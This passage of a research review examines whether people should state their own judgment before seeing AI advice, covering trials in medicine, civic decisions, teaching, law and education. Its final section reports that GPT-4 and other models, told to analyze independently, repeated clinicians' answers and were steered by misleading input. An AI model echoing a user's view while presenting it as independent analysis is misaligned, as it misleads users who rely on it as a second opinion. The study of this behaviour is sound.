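Physicians in the clinician-first group committed to an answer before they saw the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point, while 29 of the rises were by two points or more. The number of cases with a perfect score on these decisions rose from 61 to 88. Some physicians may have held on to wrong answers, but as a group they were clearly willing to change their answers, and the changes were usually improvements.

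The clinician-first group spent 57 seconds more on each case than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in the clinician-first group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the gap became a statistically significant 92 seconds, or about 15%. The 92-second gap is probably closer to the time the full procedure adds, but excluding people from only one group means the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

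### How the physicians compared with the AI alone

Everett and colleagues report two scores for the AI working alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. They give a median of 89.5% in the discussion, so the 90% is probably that median rounded. The 87% appears to be an average, like the physicians' scores of 85% and 82%, so it is the better figure to compare with them. It is based on 30 AI responses, five for each case. The AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three, which may have lowered its score.

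If the AI's score is taken as 87%, physicians who saw its answer first finished 2 points behind it, and those who gave their own answer first finished 5 points behind. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians working with it, but the physicians also showed no sign of improving on the AI's score. When the AI is this far ahead of physicians working without it (87% against 75%), a procedure that strengthens people's attachment to their own answer offers little benefit on average.

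The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's own initial answers, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case a second time. No group took a second look without the AI, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial in which 50 physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4. They attribute their better result to the structured process. That is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used it, compared with 8% in this one. If the structure did cause the improvement, it added 7 to 10 points in either order, considerably more than any effect of the order itself.

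### What the synthesis adds

After both analyses were complete, the system could combine them in a table of candidate diagnoses. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss any of it with the AI.

For the woman with the pension, a synthesis would set out the lump sum and the monthly payments side by side. It would list her family history and mortgage as her reasons, and the risk of living to 95 as the assistant's. She would not have to work out where the two views differ, and the critique would cover both options.

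The clinician-first group saw the synthesis immediately after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. The system also failed to show it in 10% of the clinician-first cases. Because the groups differed in both the order and how they received the synthesis, the trial can't establish how much of the 3-point gap is due to each.

The synthesis could have biased the comparison in either direction. If it helped physicians, answering first may have done more harm than the 3-point difference suggests, because the clinician-first group had this extra help and still scored no higher. But if seeing their own diagnosis in a table beside the AI's made physicians more reluctant to drop it, the synthesis may have hidden a benefit of answering first. The AI's analysis may also have been worse in the clinician-first group, because the AI saw the clinician's answers and often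 repeated them. A four-group trial that tested each order with and without a synthesis would separate the effects of order and synthesis. Hiding the clinician's answers from the AI until it had finished its analysis would prevent them from influencing it.

After reading the analysis, 14 of the 43 physicians in the clinician-first group asked the AI nothing further, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed something in their answers. They may have asked nothing further because comparing the AI's answer with their own was enough, or because they felt they had already done the work.

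At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so the extra step did not put people off in this trial. But these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI and were paid for the hour, so they were probably more patient than most users.

### A civic decision with 10 or 30 minutes to make it

The medical trial let physicians spend as long as they wanted on each case within the hour. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied the time as well as the order. Its 393 participants, recruited online in the United States, played city council members. A company that had contaminated the town's water offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants decided whether to accept the offer and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

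Participants worked from seven documents of uneven quality, including a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and a birthday interview with the company's founder. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with all seven documents loaded. Depending on their group, participants could use it only in the first third of their time, throughout, only in the last third, or never. Half of the groups had 10 minutes, which had felt rushed in pilot tests, and the other half had 30.

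The essay score added a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and subtracted points for inventions, repetitions and writing errors. An AI model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand. The two sets of grades agreed well. Because the task has no right answer, the score measures how much relevant reasoning people wrote down rather than whether they made the right decision.

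| | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall of the seven documents, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot early scored about twice as high as those who got it late. The late group had to wait almost seven minutes, and 38% of them reported making little or no use of it. Early and continuous access both led to significantly higher scores than late access, but neither was significantly better than having no chatbot, so the experiment leaves open whether early help is better than none when time is short.

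With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and those who had started by themselves scored higher. The interaction between access timing and time limit was significant, so the effect of access timing depended on how long people had. But none of the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes was significant. The late-access group scored 1.26 points higher than the early-access group, a gap roughly twice its standard error. That might have been significant as a single test, but it was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The 30-minute result is therefore a trend, although Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance.

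Comparing early with late access isolates the effect of order better than the medical trial does, because both groups spent the same amount of time with the chatbot and the same amount alone. The early group at 30 minutes had 20 minutes alone after losing the chatbot but seem to have made little use of them. Compared with people who had only 10 minutes, they wrote 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while the late group wrote 1.80 more. People with continuous access consulted fewer documents while writing than those with no chatbot (2.42 against 3.63).

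People with early access commonly used the chatbot to summarize documents or check facts, and most had not asked it to make the decision for them. A summary directs the reader to some documents and considerations before others, and Zhi and colleagues suggest that this was enough to fix the direction of people's later thinking. If so, an assistant could anchor its user without recommending anything.

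### Remembering the documents and seeing the other side

After finishing their essays, participants summarized as many of the documents as they could from memory. With 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot remembered an average of 2.99 of the seven documents, significantly more than the 2.03 remembered by those with continuous access. The early-access group also remembered fewer than the no-access group, but the difference was just short of significant. The late-access group scored between those two. With only 10 minutes, all groups remembered about two documents. Because the late group did not remember significantly more than the early group, these results are better evidence that having the chatbot throughout reduces recall than that the order matters.

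One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for the company's offer and the number against it. At 30 minutes, people with late access were significantly less one-sided than people without the chatbot, although the two groups wrote almost the same number of arguments. People with continuous access were also less one-sided, but they wrote fewer arguments altogether, which limits how large the difference can be.

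A calculation helps to separate the two explanations. If every valid argument counted for one side or the other, subtracting one-sidedness from the total and halving the result gives the average number of arguments on the less favored side. That average is 0.9 for people with late access, 0.5 for those with continuous access, and 0.4 for those with early access or none. Only the late group included noticeably more opposing arguments in their essays.

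The saved drafts suggest how this happened. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments in favor, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. One asked it whether the city should accept, read its list of pros and cons, and added the argument that the offer would bring immediate financial relief.

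This is the best evidence in the experiment for letting people start alone. Essay scores were almost the same with late access as with no chatbot (5.77 against 5.76), but late access brought in considerations that people had missed. The woman with the pension might benefit in the same way if she first thought mainly about an early death and the assistant's answer then raised the possibility of a long life.

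Zhi and colleagues recommend that assistants ask users for their initial thoughts before helping, but they did not test this recommendation. Their late group read and wrote for 20 minutes before using the chatbot, a much larger commitment than typing a sentence about which way one leans. They also did not plant bad advice in the chatbot's answers, and they found no instance of it misrepresenting a document, so the experiment cannot show whether starting alone protects people from a model's mistakes.

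That gap matters most for people in a hurry, because early help looked best for them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an image-reading AI. The experts made some of their estimates in each round under time pressure. Overall the AI improved their accuracy, but under time pressure its estimates influenced theirs more, and when they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one, the resulting errors were larger. The experts always worked alone first, so the study did not test whether order matters. But its results suggest that hurried people should get the answer at once only if it is likely to be right.

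### Ideas written before and after seeing the model's

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having writers list their own ideas before using AI. Sixty people listed ideas to support a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. This task was closer to preparing an argument than to creative writing, though Zhi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about creative writing. Half the participants could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

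The group that started alone submitted more ideas, an average of 5.57 against 3.87, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). They also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which could account for some of the extra ideas. The wording of their ideas overlapped significantly less with GPT-4's, partly because they could not copy from the GPT-4 panel before it opened. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

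Order had a clearer effect on how people felt about the work. On seven-point scales, those who started alone reported more ownership of the result (4.99 against 3.97) and more control over the process (4.40 against 3.42). They also credited themselves more and GPT-4 less. Their confidence in their own creativity stayed about the same during the task, while people who used GPT-4 from the start became less confident in theirs. One of them wrote that the AI produced ideas so fast that thinking seemed pointless.

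Qin and colleagues say that order improves the ideas by changing these feelings. But they did not grade the ideas, and they had told participants not to worry about whether the ideas were factual. A sense of ownership is valuable to a writer, and may matter to someone making a personal decision they will have to live with. It is less clearly good when the adviser knows better, since people who feel that a conclusion is theirs may be slower to abandon it.

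### When the model's advice is misleading

Unlike these three trials, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) deliberately gave people bad advice, so it could measure how well answering first guards against it. The trial randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice before answering, or to work without AI. For each of 12 short classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

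GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that six were correct and six contained a plausible teaching error. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

Among people who saw misleading advice, those who had answered first had 1.91 times the odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that they were right nearly twice as often. For example, if 30% of answers were right in the group that saw the advice first, 45% would be right in the group that answered first. Those who had answered first also had 60% lower odds of copying the misleading plan and reason in full.

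When the advice was correct, people who had answered first did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.82), but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so Yan is right not to treat this as proof that answering first does no harm. If 70% of the advice-first group had been right, the interval would be compatible with 58% to 72% in the answer-first group.

This experiment is a better test of order than the medical trial for two reasons. The advice-first group also reviewed and resubmitted their answers, so both groups had a second look at each scenario. The text of the advice was also fixed in advance, so the person's first answer could not influence it. But fixing the advice makes the experiment less like a conversation, in which an assistant reads the user's view and may adapt to it. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, far more than a good model would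 produce on questions like these.

Legal decisions show a similar pattern. In the first of two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 Spanish adults read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. They saw an assessment from an invented AI system either before or after making their own judgment. The assessment was right in the first two cases and contradicted the evidence in the third. People judged less accurately if they saw the wrong assessment before making their own judgment.

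The researchers modeled the task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Participants in the judgment-first group, however, gave their verdicts before seeing the AI's assessment, so its mistake could not have affected them. Comparing these verdicts with the other group's shows how much damage a wrong assessment does when it comes first. The next step, when participants confirm or modify the AI's assessment, shows whether people who have already reached a verdict resist it.

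### Trials in which everyone answers first

In several recent studies, all participants give their own answer before seeing AI advice, with no comparison group that sees the advice first. These studies cannot measure the effect of order, but they can show whether people still change their answers after committing to them.

In one of these, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions, with a chance to revise each answer after seeing or consulting GPT-4. The trial randomized whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency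 department with a full dose of aspirin. Like the clinician-first group in the larger trial, they were willing to change their answers. GPT-4 had an advantage because it received a written description of a subtle abnormality that the physicians had to spot on a heart tracing.

Results were less encouraging for a decision about money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. However, everyone who received advice had already stated a non-binding preference, while the group without advice had not. Stating a preference may have made people less open to persuasion, but the study couldn't test this because it had no group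 that received advice without stating a preference first.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) comes closer to ordinary financial advice. Participants made eight financial choices, and an AI confirmed each one or recommended a better option. The researchers varied whether the AI stayed silent on two of the eight, so the trial tests the effect of withholding advice when the person always answers first. Other medical trials do not vary who answers first. For example, the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared 53 participants who had AI help with 44 who did not.

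### What order alone changes

The best-supported effect of answering first is that people follow bad advice less often. When trainee teachers were given identical advice, those who answered first were less likely to adopt its errors. The Everett trial found no such benefit in its total scores, but it had little chance to find one because GPT-4 was usually right and scored well above the unaided physicians. Both results would follow if answering first makes people rely somewhat more on their own judgment, which helps when that judgment is better than the advice and hurts when it is worse.

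*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) reports similar findings from a simulation of a person and an AI working on a problem one after the other. The better the person's work, the more it helped to put the AI second. When a strong performer went first, the average result was better than the best result from any version in which the AI went first. The simulation had no human participants, but it gives a reason to expect different results from specialists and beginners.

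Starting without the model also leads people to borrow less of its wording and feel that more of the result is theirs. The civic experiment suggests that they may end up with a more balanced case if they have time to use the model afterwards. None of these trials has shown that answering first makes decisions more accurate overall when the language model is usually right.

The trials also used a much more demanding first step than most assistants could ask for. The physicians wrote out three diagnoses with evidence, the trainee teachers chose both a plan and a reason for it, and the late group in the civic experiment had 20 minutes with the documents. A user who types "probably the lump sum, because of the mortgage" has done far less thinking before seeing the answer, and may be less protected as a result.

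## Withholding the answer so that the user learns

The trials so far mostly measured how well people did with the AI's help. Teachers have a different reason for making students try a problem before showing them the answer. They want the students to be able to solve the next one alone.

Suppose a student tries to work out 5/6 − 1/3 by subtracting the tops and bottoms separately, and gets 4/3. The student may still learn more from this failed attempt than from reading the solution. They had to search their memory for a method, and recalling something tends to strengthen the memory more than rereading does. They may also notice that 4/3 is larger than the 5/6 they started with, and realize there is a gap in what they know. When they see the correct answer, 1/2, they can compare the two methods and find the step they missed, turning 1/3 into 2/6. A student who reads the solution first may follow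 every line without discovering that they couldn't have produced it. But the benefit depends on seeing a correct solution afterwards, because otherwise the student may only have practiced the mistake.

### A better answer now or a more able person later

A designer may have an assistant ask for the user's judgment first to improve the current decision or to make the user more capable later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between using existing skills and forming new ones. Records of how people use AI at work show the use of existing skills much more readily than the formation of new ones. To find out what someone has learned, researchers need to test them later without the AI.

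Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research, a co-author of *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), compares AI tools to steroids, running shoes and a coach. Steroids improve performance now but can leave people worse off later, running shoes help only while people wear them, and a coach leaves people better at the sport. A tool could help someone with a single decision and still do little to improve their skill.

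### Trying before or after the explanation

Kumar and colleagues directly tested whether people should attempt a problem before seeing the explanation. About 1,200 online workers practiced on problems like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. Some attempted each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. In both groups, people saw the answer alone, with GPT-4's standard explanation, or with an explanation from a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a tutor. For one problem, the standard version gave an obscure formula, while the tutor version suggested choosing a convenient value for an unknown number.

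*Research Roundup*, from the education blog EdTech Evolved, describes a study in which participants practiced on two problems, played a game for a minute and then solved two new problems without help. People who had seen explanations during practice did better on the new problems than those who had seen only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried first. Among people who saw explanations, trying first gave an advantage of more than 10%, according to the blog. But explanations also helped people who read them before trying, so seeing the solution first did not prevent learning.

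In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from correct answers alone. A flawed explanation can evidently still teach a useful method. It would be much less useful to the woman with the pension, who needs the right answer.

These results come from a 2023 experiment that used a now-old model and measured learning over a few minutes. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* notes that the questions were multiple-choice and that no group read ordinary textbook explanations for comparison. The experiment is evidence that trying first helps people learn a method, but it can't show whether anyone remembered it the next day.

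### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

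The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

| | Notes and textbook | Ordinary chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
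| Exam score, unaided | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The score for each AI group is the average for students without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's system. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Students with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI, but no better on the exam. They still believed the tutor had improved their exam performance, and students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize that it had lowered their exam scores.

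Students may have scored lower on the exam because they had learned the chatbot's mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. They also estimated how the effect on exam scores varied with the chatbot's error rate. Their figures imply a loss of 3.5 points on a problem that it always got right, about two-thirds of the average loss, so mistakes do not seem to be the main cause. However, the 3.5-point estimate is imprecise and not significantly different from zero. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?", and the researchers' preferred explanation is that students used the chatbot as a "crutch".

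The trial can't show how much withholding the answer helped, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. The trial could have separated the two effects by including a tutor that had the solutions and gave them on request. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a new trial could better isolate the effect of withholding. More capable models won't necessarily teach better, though. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT.

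### Persistence after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with GPT-5. People practiced fraction problems in two of them and reading comprehension questions in the third. Some could consult the AI during practice, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

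| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved unaided, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved unaided, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak students with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before practice, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

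The comparison group in the fraction experiments worked alone, in roughly the ask-first order, and attempted each problem they didn't skip. Anyone in the experiments who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution beside it, so people working alone could learn from their mistakes. People who copied a correct answer from the AI had no mistake of their own to learn from.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of people with access who said they used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores before practice, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. As with the Turkish tutor, hints were associated with avoiding a loss rather than with learning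 more than people did without AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, nobody earned more for correct answers, and the test followed immediately. Some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, and the effect could have worn off within an hour.

### Skill loss in ordinary use

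*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high-school students, but there was no detectable change for fifth graders.

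The researchers also found that college students' odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems in supervised tests, where they could not use AI. That would be a drop from 70% correct to about 64%, for example. The odds rose in unsupervised tests, so a change in the curriculum or the students is unlikely to explain the fall. But the records don't show who used AI, and the estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

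Programmers may lose practice in the same way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar library. Those who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later unaided test. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but gain different amounts of skill, depending on whether they use it to support their practice or to replace it. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other differences between the programmers.

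The medical evidence is also observational. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of endoscopists, who look inside the body with a camera. Their results after routine exposure to AI were consistent with a loss of skill. If doctors do lose skill this way, they would become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### When an ordinary chatbot helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some could use any AI tools they liked, including a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, while others could not use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without AI access scored 56.3%, and those with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the advantage was still 5.1 points.

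Cheating may explain part of the first gain, since students with access to AI were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules during that test. The researchers estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. The later result is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with the idea that people learn only if an assistant withholds answers.

The tasks may explain the difference. Students practicing mathematics are trying to learn to solve problems, so an assistant that solves the problems for them takes away their practice. The Middlebury students were learning facts and concepts, and most often asked the AI to explain them. The online workers in the SAT experiment also learned from GPT-4's explanations, whether they saw them before or after trying the problems. But in the water-contamination experiment, among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered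 fewer documents than those without it.

Among the Middlebury students who used the AI, about half mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and they kept much of their test advantage a week later. About a third had it do the work for them. They wrote better essays than students without AI while they had access to it, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote unaided. Students again chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons can't show that asking for explanations caused the lasting gain.

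### Study modes

AI companies have built the hint-giving approach into their general assistants. ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, all introduced in 2025, lead students towards an answer with questions, hints and step-by-step explanations. These modes are optional. A ChatGPT user can switch study mode off mid-conversation, and anyone can start an ordinary chat and ask for the solution.

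Staff made sure that the Turkish students used no other program. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that some may still have lost interest once they realized that the tutor would not give them answers. Liu and colleagues expect Socratic assistants, which teach by asking questions, to be only "band-aids" as long as instant answers remain so tempting.

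None of these trials tested the three companies' study modes. Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the closest one in March 2026, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All of the students practiced mathematics on a platform with videos, feedback and worked solutions. A randomly chosen group also had an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers. This comparison is more demanding than the one in the Turkish trial, because students without the tutor still had feedback and solutions.

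In the first exercise, students with the tutor completed about one question fewer and spent 1.64 minutes longer on each question, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, the clearest gain was among students who had been required to get three correct answers in a row before moving on. Among them, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on a question of the kind they had practiced in the first exercise, though the difference was only marginally significant. The requirement made students much more likely to get three in a row but did not clearly improve their later scores. A study mode could likewise make practice look much more successful without teaching much.

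### The Bocconi and OpenAI trial

In another large trial, ChatGPT and training in critical thinking improved students' work in different ways. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, studied 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes at Bocconi University in Milan. They randomly assigned each class to get ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a short game on causal reasoning, both, or neither. The game taught students to explain why an idea should work and what would show that it had failed. All the students then had 45 minutes to recommend, in up to 180 words, how the university shop could attract more alumni.

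OpenAI was closely involved in the study. Two of the paper's twelve authors work there, one of them also at Duke University, and two others contributed, one as an OpenAI employee and one as a paid contractor. Bocconi had also signed a two-year agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to its students and staff, according to MediaLaws' *Training the Mind in the Age of Machines*. These ties are a reason to compare OpenAI's description of the results with the paper itself, though they don't invalidate a randomized trial.

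Students with neither ChatGPT nor the reasoning game had an average grade of 2.09 on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT raised the average by 0.86 points. The game did not improve grades, but students who played it offered a wider variety of ideas, and their ideas differed more from those of their classmates. ChatGPT alone had little effect on variety. Students who had both scored about as well as those with only ChatGPT, and their ideas were about as varied as those of students who only played the game. Their arguments were also more logically coherent than the effect of either one alone would predict.

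OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) calls these effects complementary. That is fair in the sense that each treatment improved something different, but combining them did not raise grades more than ChatGPT alone did. Graders tended to mark students down for explaining mechanisms or saying when an idea might fail, the habits the game had taught.

The trial had no unaided test, so its results don't contradict the losses in the mathematics trials. Students in the Turkish classrooms also produced better work while they had AI. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the students learned the content of their improved recommendations or merely got it from ChatGPT. They find it encouraging that students kept applying their training when ChatGPT was available. But they had told the trained students to apply it, so the trial doesn't show whether students would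 do so unprompted a month later.

OpenAI also writes that students weren't just handing their assignments over to the assistant, because they had to choose what to ask and what to submit. The trial did not track how students reached their answers, so it provides little evidence of how much thinking they did themselves. It also did not vary whether the student or the assistant answered first. At most, it suggests that teaching people to reason before they use an assistant can preserve some variety in what they produce.

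### An adult who wants a decision

The woman with the pension will choose between a lump sum and a lifetime income only once, so learning to compare them would be of little use to her afterwards. An assistant that gave only hints would leave her with the hardest part of the decision, and she could reasonably regard that as a refusal. She asked only for a recommendation and, unlike a student who turns on a study mode, has not agreed to slower help.

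Trying first, as in the SAT experiment, suits her better because participants still received the full answer and explanation. But she would learn less from comparing her view with the assistant's than a mathematics student learns from comparing an attempt with the solution. A wrong answer to a fraction problem goes wrong at a particular step, whereas she and the assistant may disagree because they weigh her family history differently, without either being mistaken.

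Asking first to help people learn makes more sense when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and have to catch the AI's mistakes. A trainee doctor who always reads the AI's diagnosis first may get little practice at diagnosing alone. Spending an extra minute on each case to make their own diagnosis first might be worthwhile even if it didn't help the current patient, provided that later tests without the AI showed that the doctor's skill had improved.

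## How the user's stated view changes the model's answer

Asking for the user's judgment first keeps the assistant's answer from anchoring the user, but it also means the assistant reads the user's answer before giving its own. Language models can anchor on what they read, as people do, so asking first may instead bias the assistant's answer toward the user's.

The trial with 70 physicians showed signs that the physician's view changed the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently before considering anything the physician had written. They suspected from the transcripts that it was not doing so, and after the trial they checked a sample of 58 encounters, half from each group. They counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three diagnoses that a physician in the clinician-first group had written down for the same case.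 This happened in 3% of encounters when the AI had received only the case, and in 48% when it had also received the physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

The sample is small (one encounter out of 29 against 14), it covers only two of the six cases, and nobody planned the comparison in advance. But chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in the diagnoses. Many physicians who thought they were getting a second opinion got an answer that partly repeated their own.

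### Content steering and sycophancy

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) use the term "content steering" for when a model's answer includes points from the user that the model would not have produced alone.

Content steering and sycophancy can occur together, but they look different to the user. If the woman with the pension says she prefers the lump sum and the assistant calls this an excellent choice, she can see that it is agreeing with her and discount the praise. But she may read the assistant's own analysis, focused on family history and debt, and conclude that an independent adviser has noticed the same things she did.

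Users want the assistant to take the facts they give into account, so their input should have some influence on its answer. But if a user's conclusion also changes the answer, the assistant's agreement is much weaker evidence that the user is right. In the earlier two-option example, where the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the answers they shared were right 86% of the time. If the AI instead copies the person's answer on a random 30% of questions, its own accuracy falls only to 74%, but the shared answers are right just 75% of the time. An answer they agree on is then barely more likely to be right than any other answer from the AI, and the person cannot tell this from the replies.

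### Sixty-one published cases

Lopez and colleagues measured steering with 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which describes a difficult case and then the reasoning of the doctors who diagnosed it. They cut each record off before the reasoning began and gave it to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before replying. Each configuration answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions.

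In the first condition, the model saw only the case. In the second, it also saw an expert's list of sensible next steps and possible diagnoses, including the right one. In the third, the researchers made the list misleading by deleting the right diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly order. Whenever they included a list, they told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

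The models mimicked the clinician. In the median configuration, 65.8% of answers given without seeing the clinician's list shared at least three diagnoses with it. That share rose to 93.5% after the model had seen the list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

After expert input, the models' lists included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. After misleading input, the lists included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The table shows how much the models differed.

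| Model | Change after misleading input (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but contained no argument for any particular wrong one. Models that could have named the right diagnosis without the list became less likely to do so, although the poor next steps may also have misled them. An assistant can therefore overlook something because the user left it out. If the woman with the pension writes only about dying early, an easily steered assistant may be less likely to mention that she could live to 95, the consideration she most needs from it.

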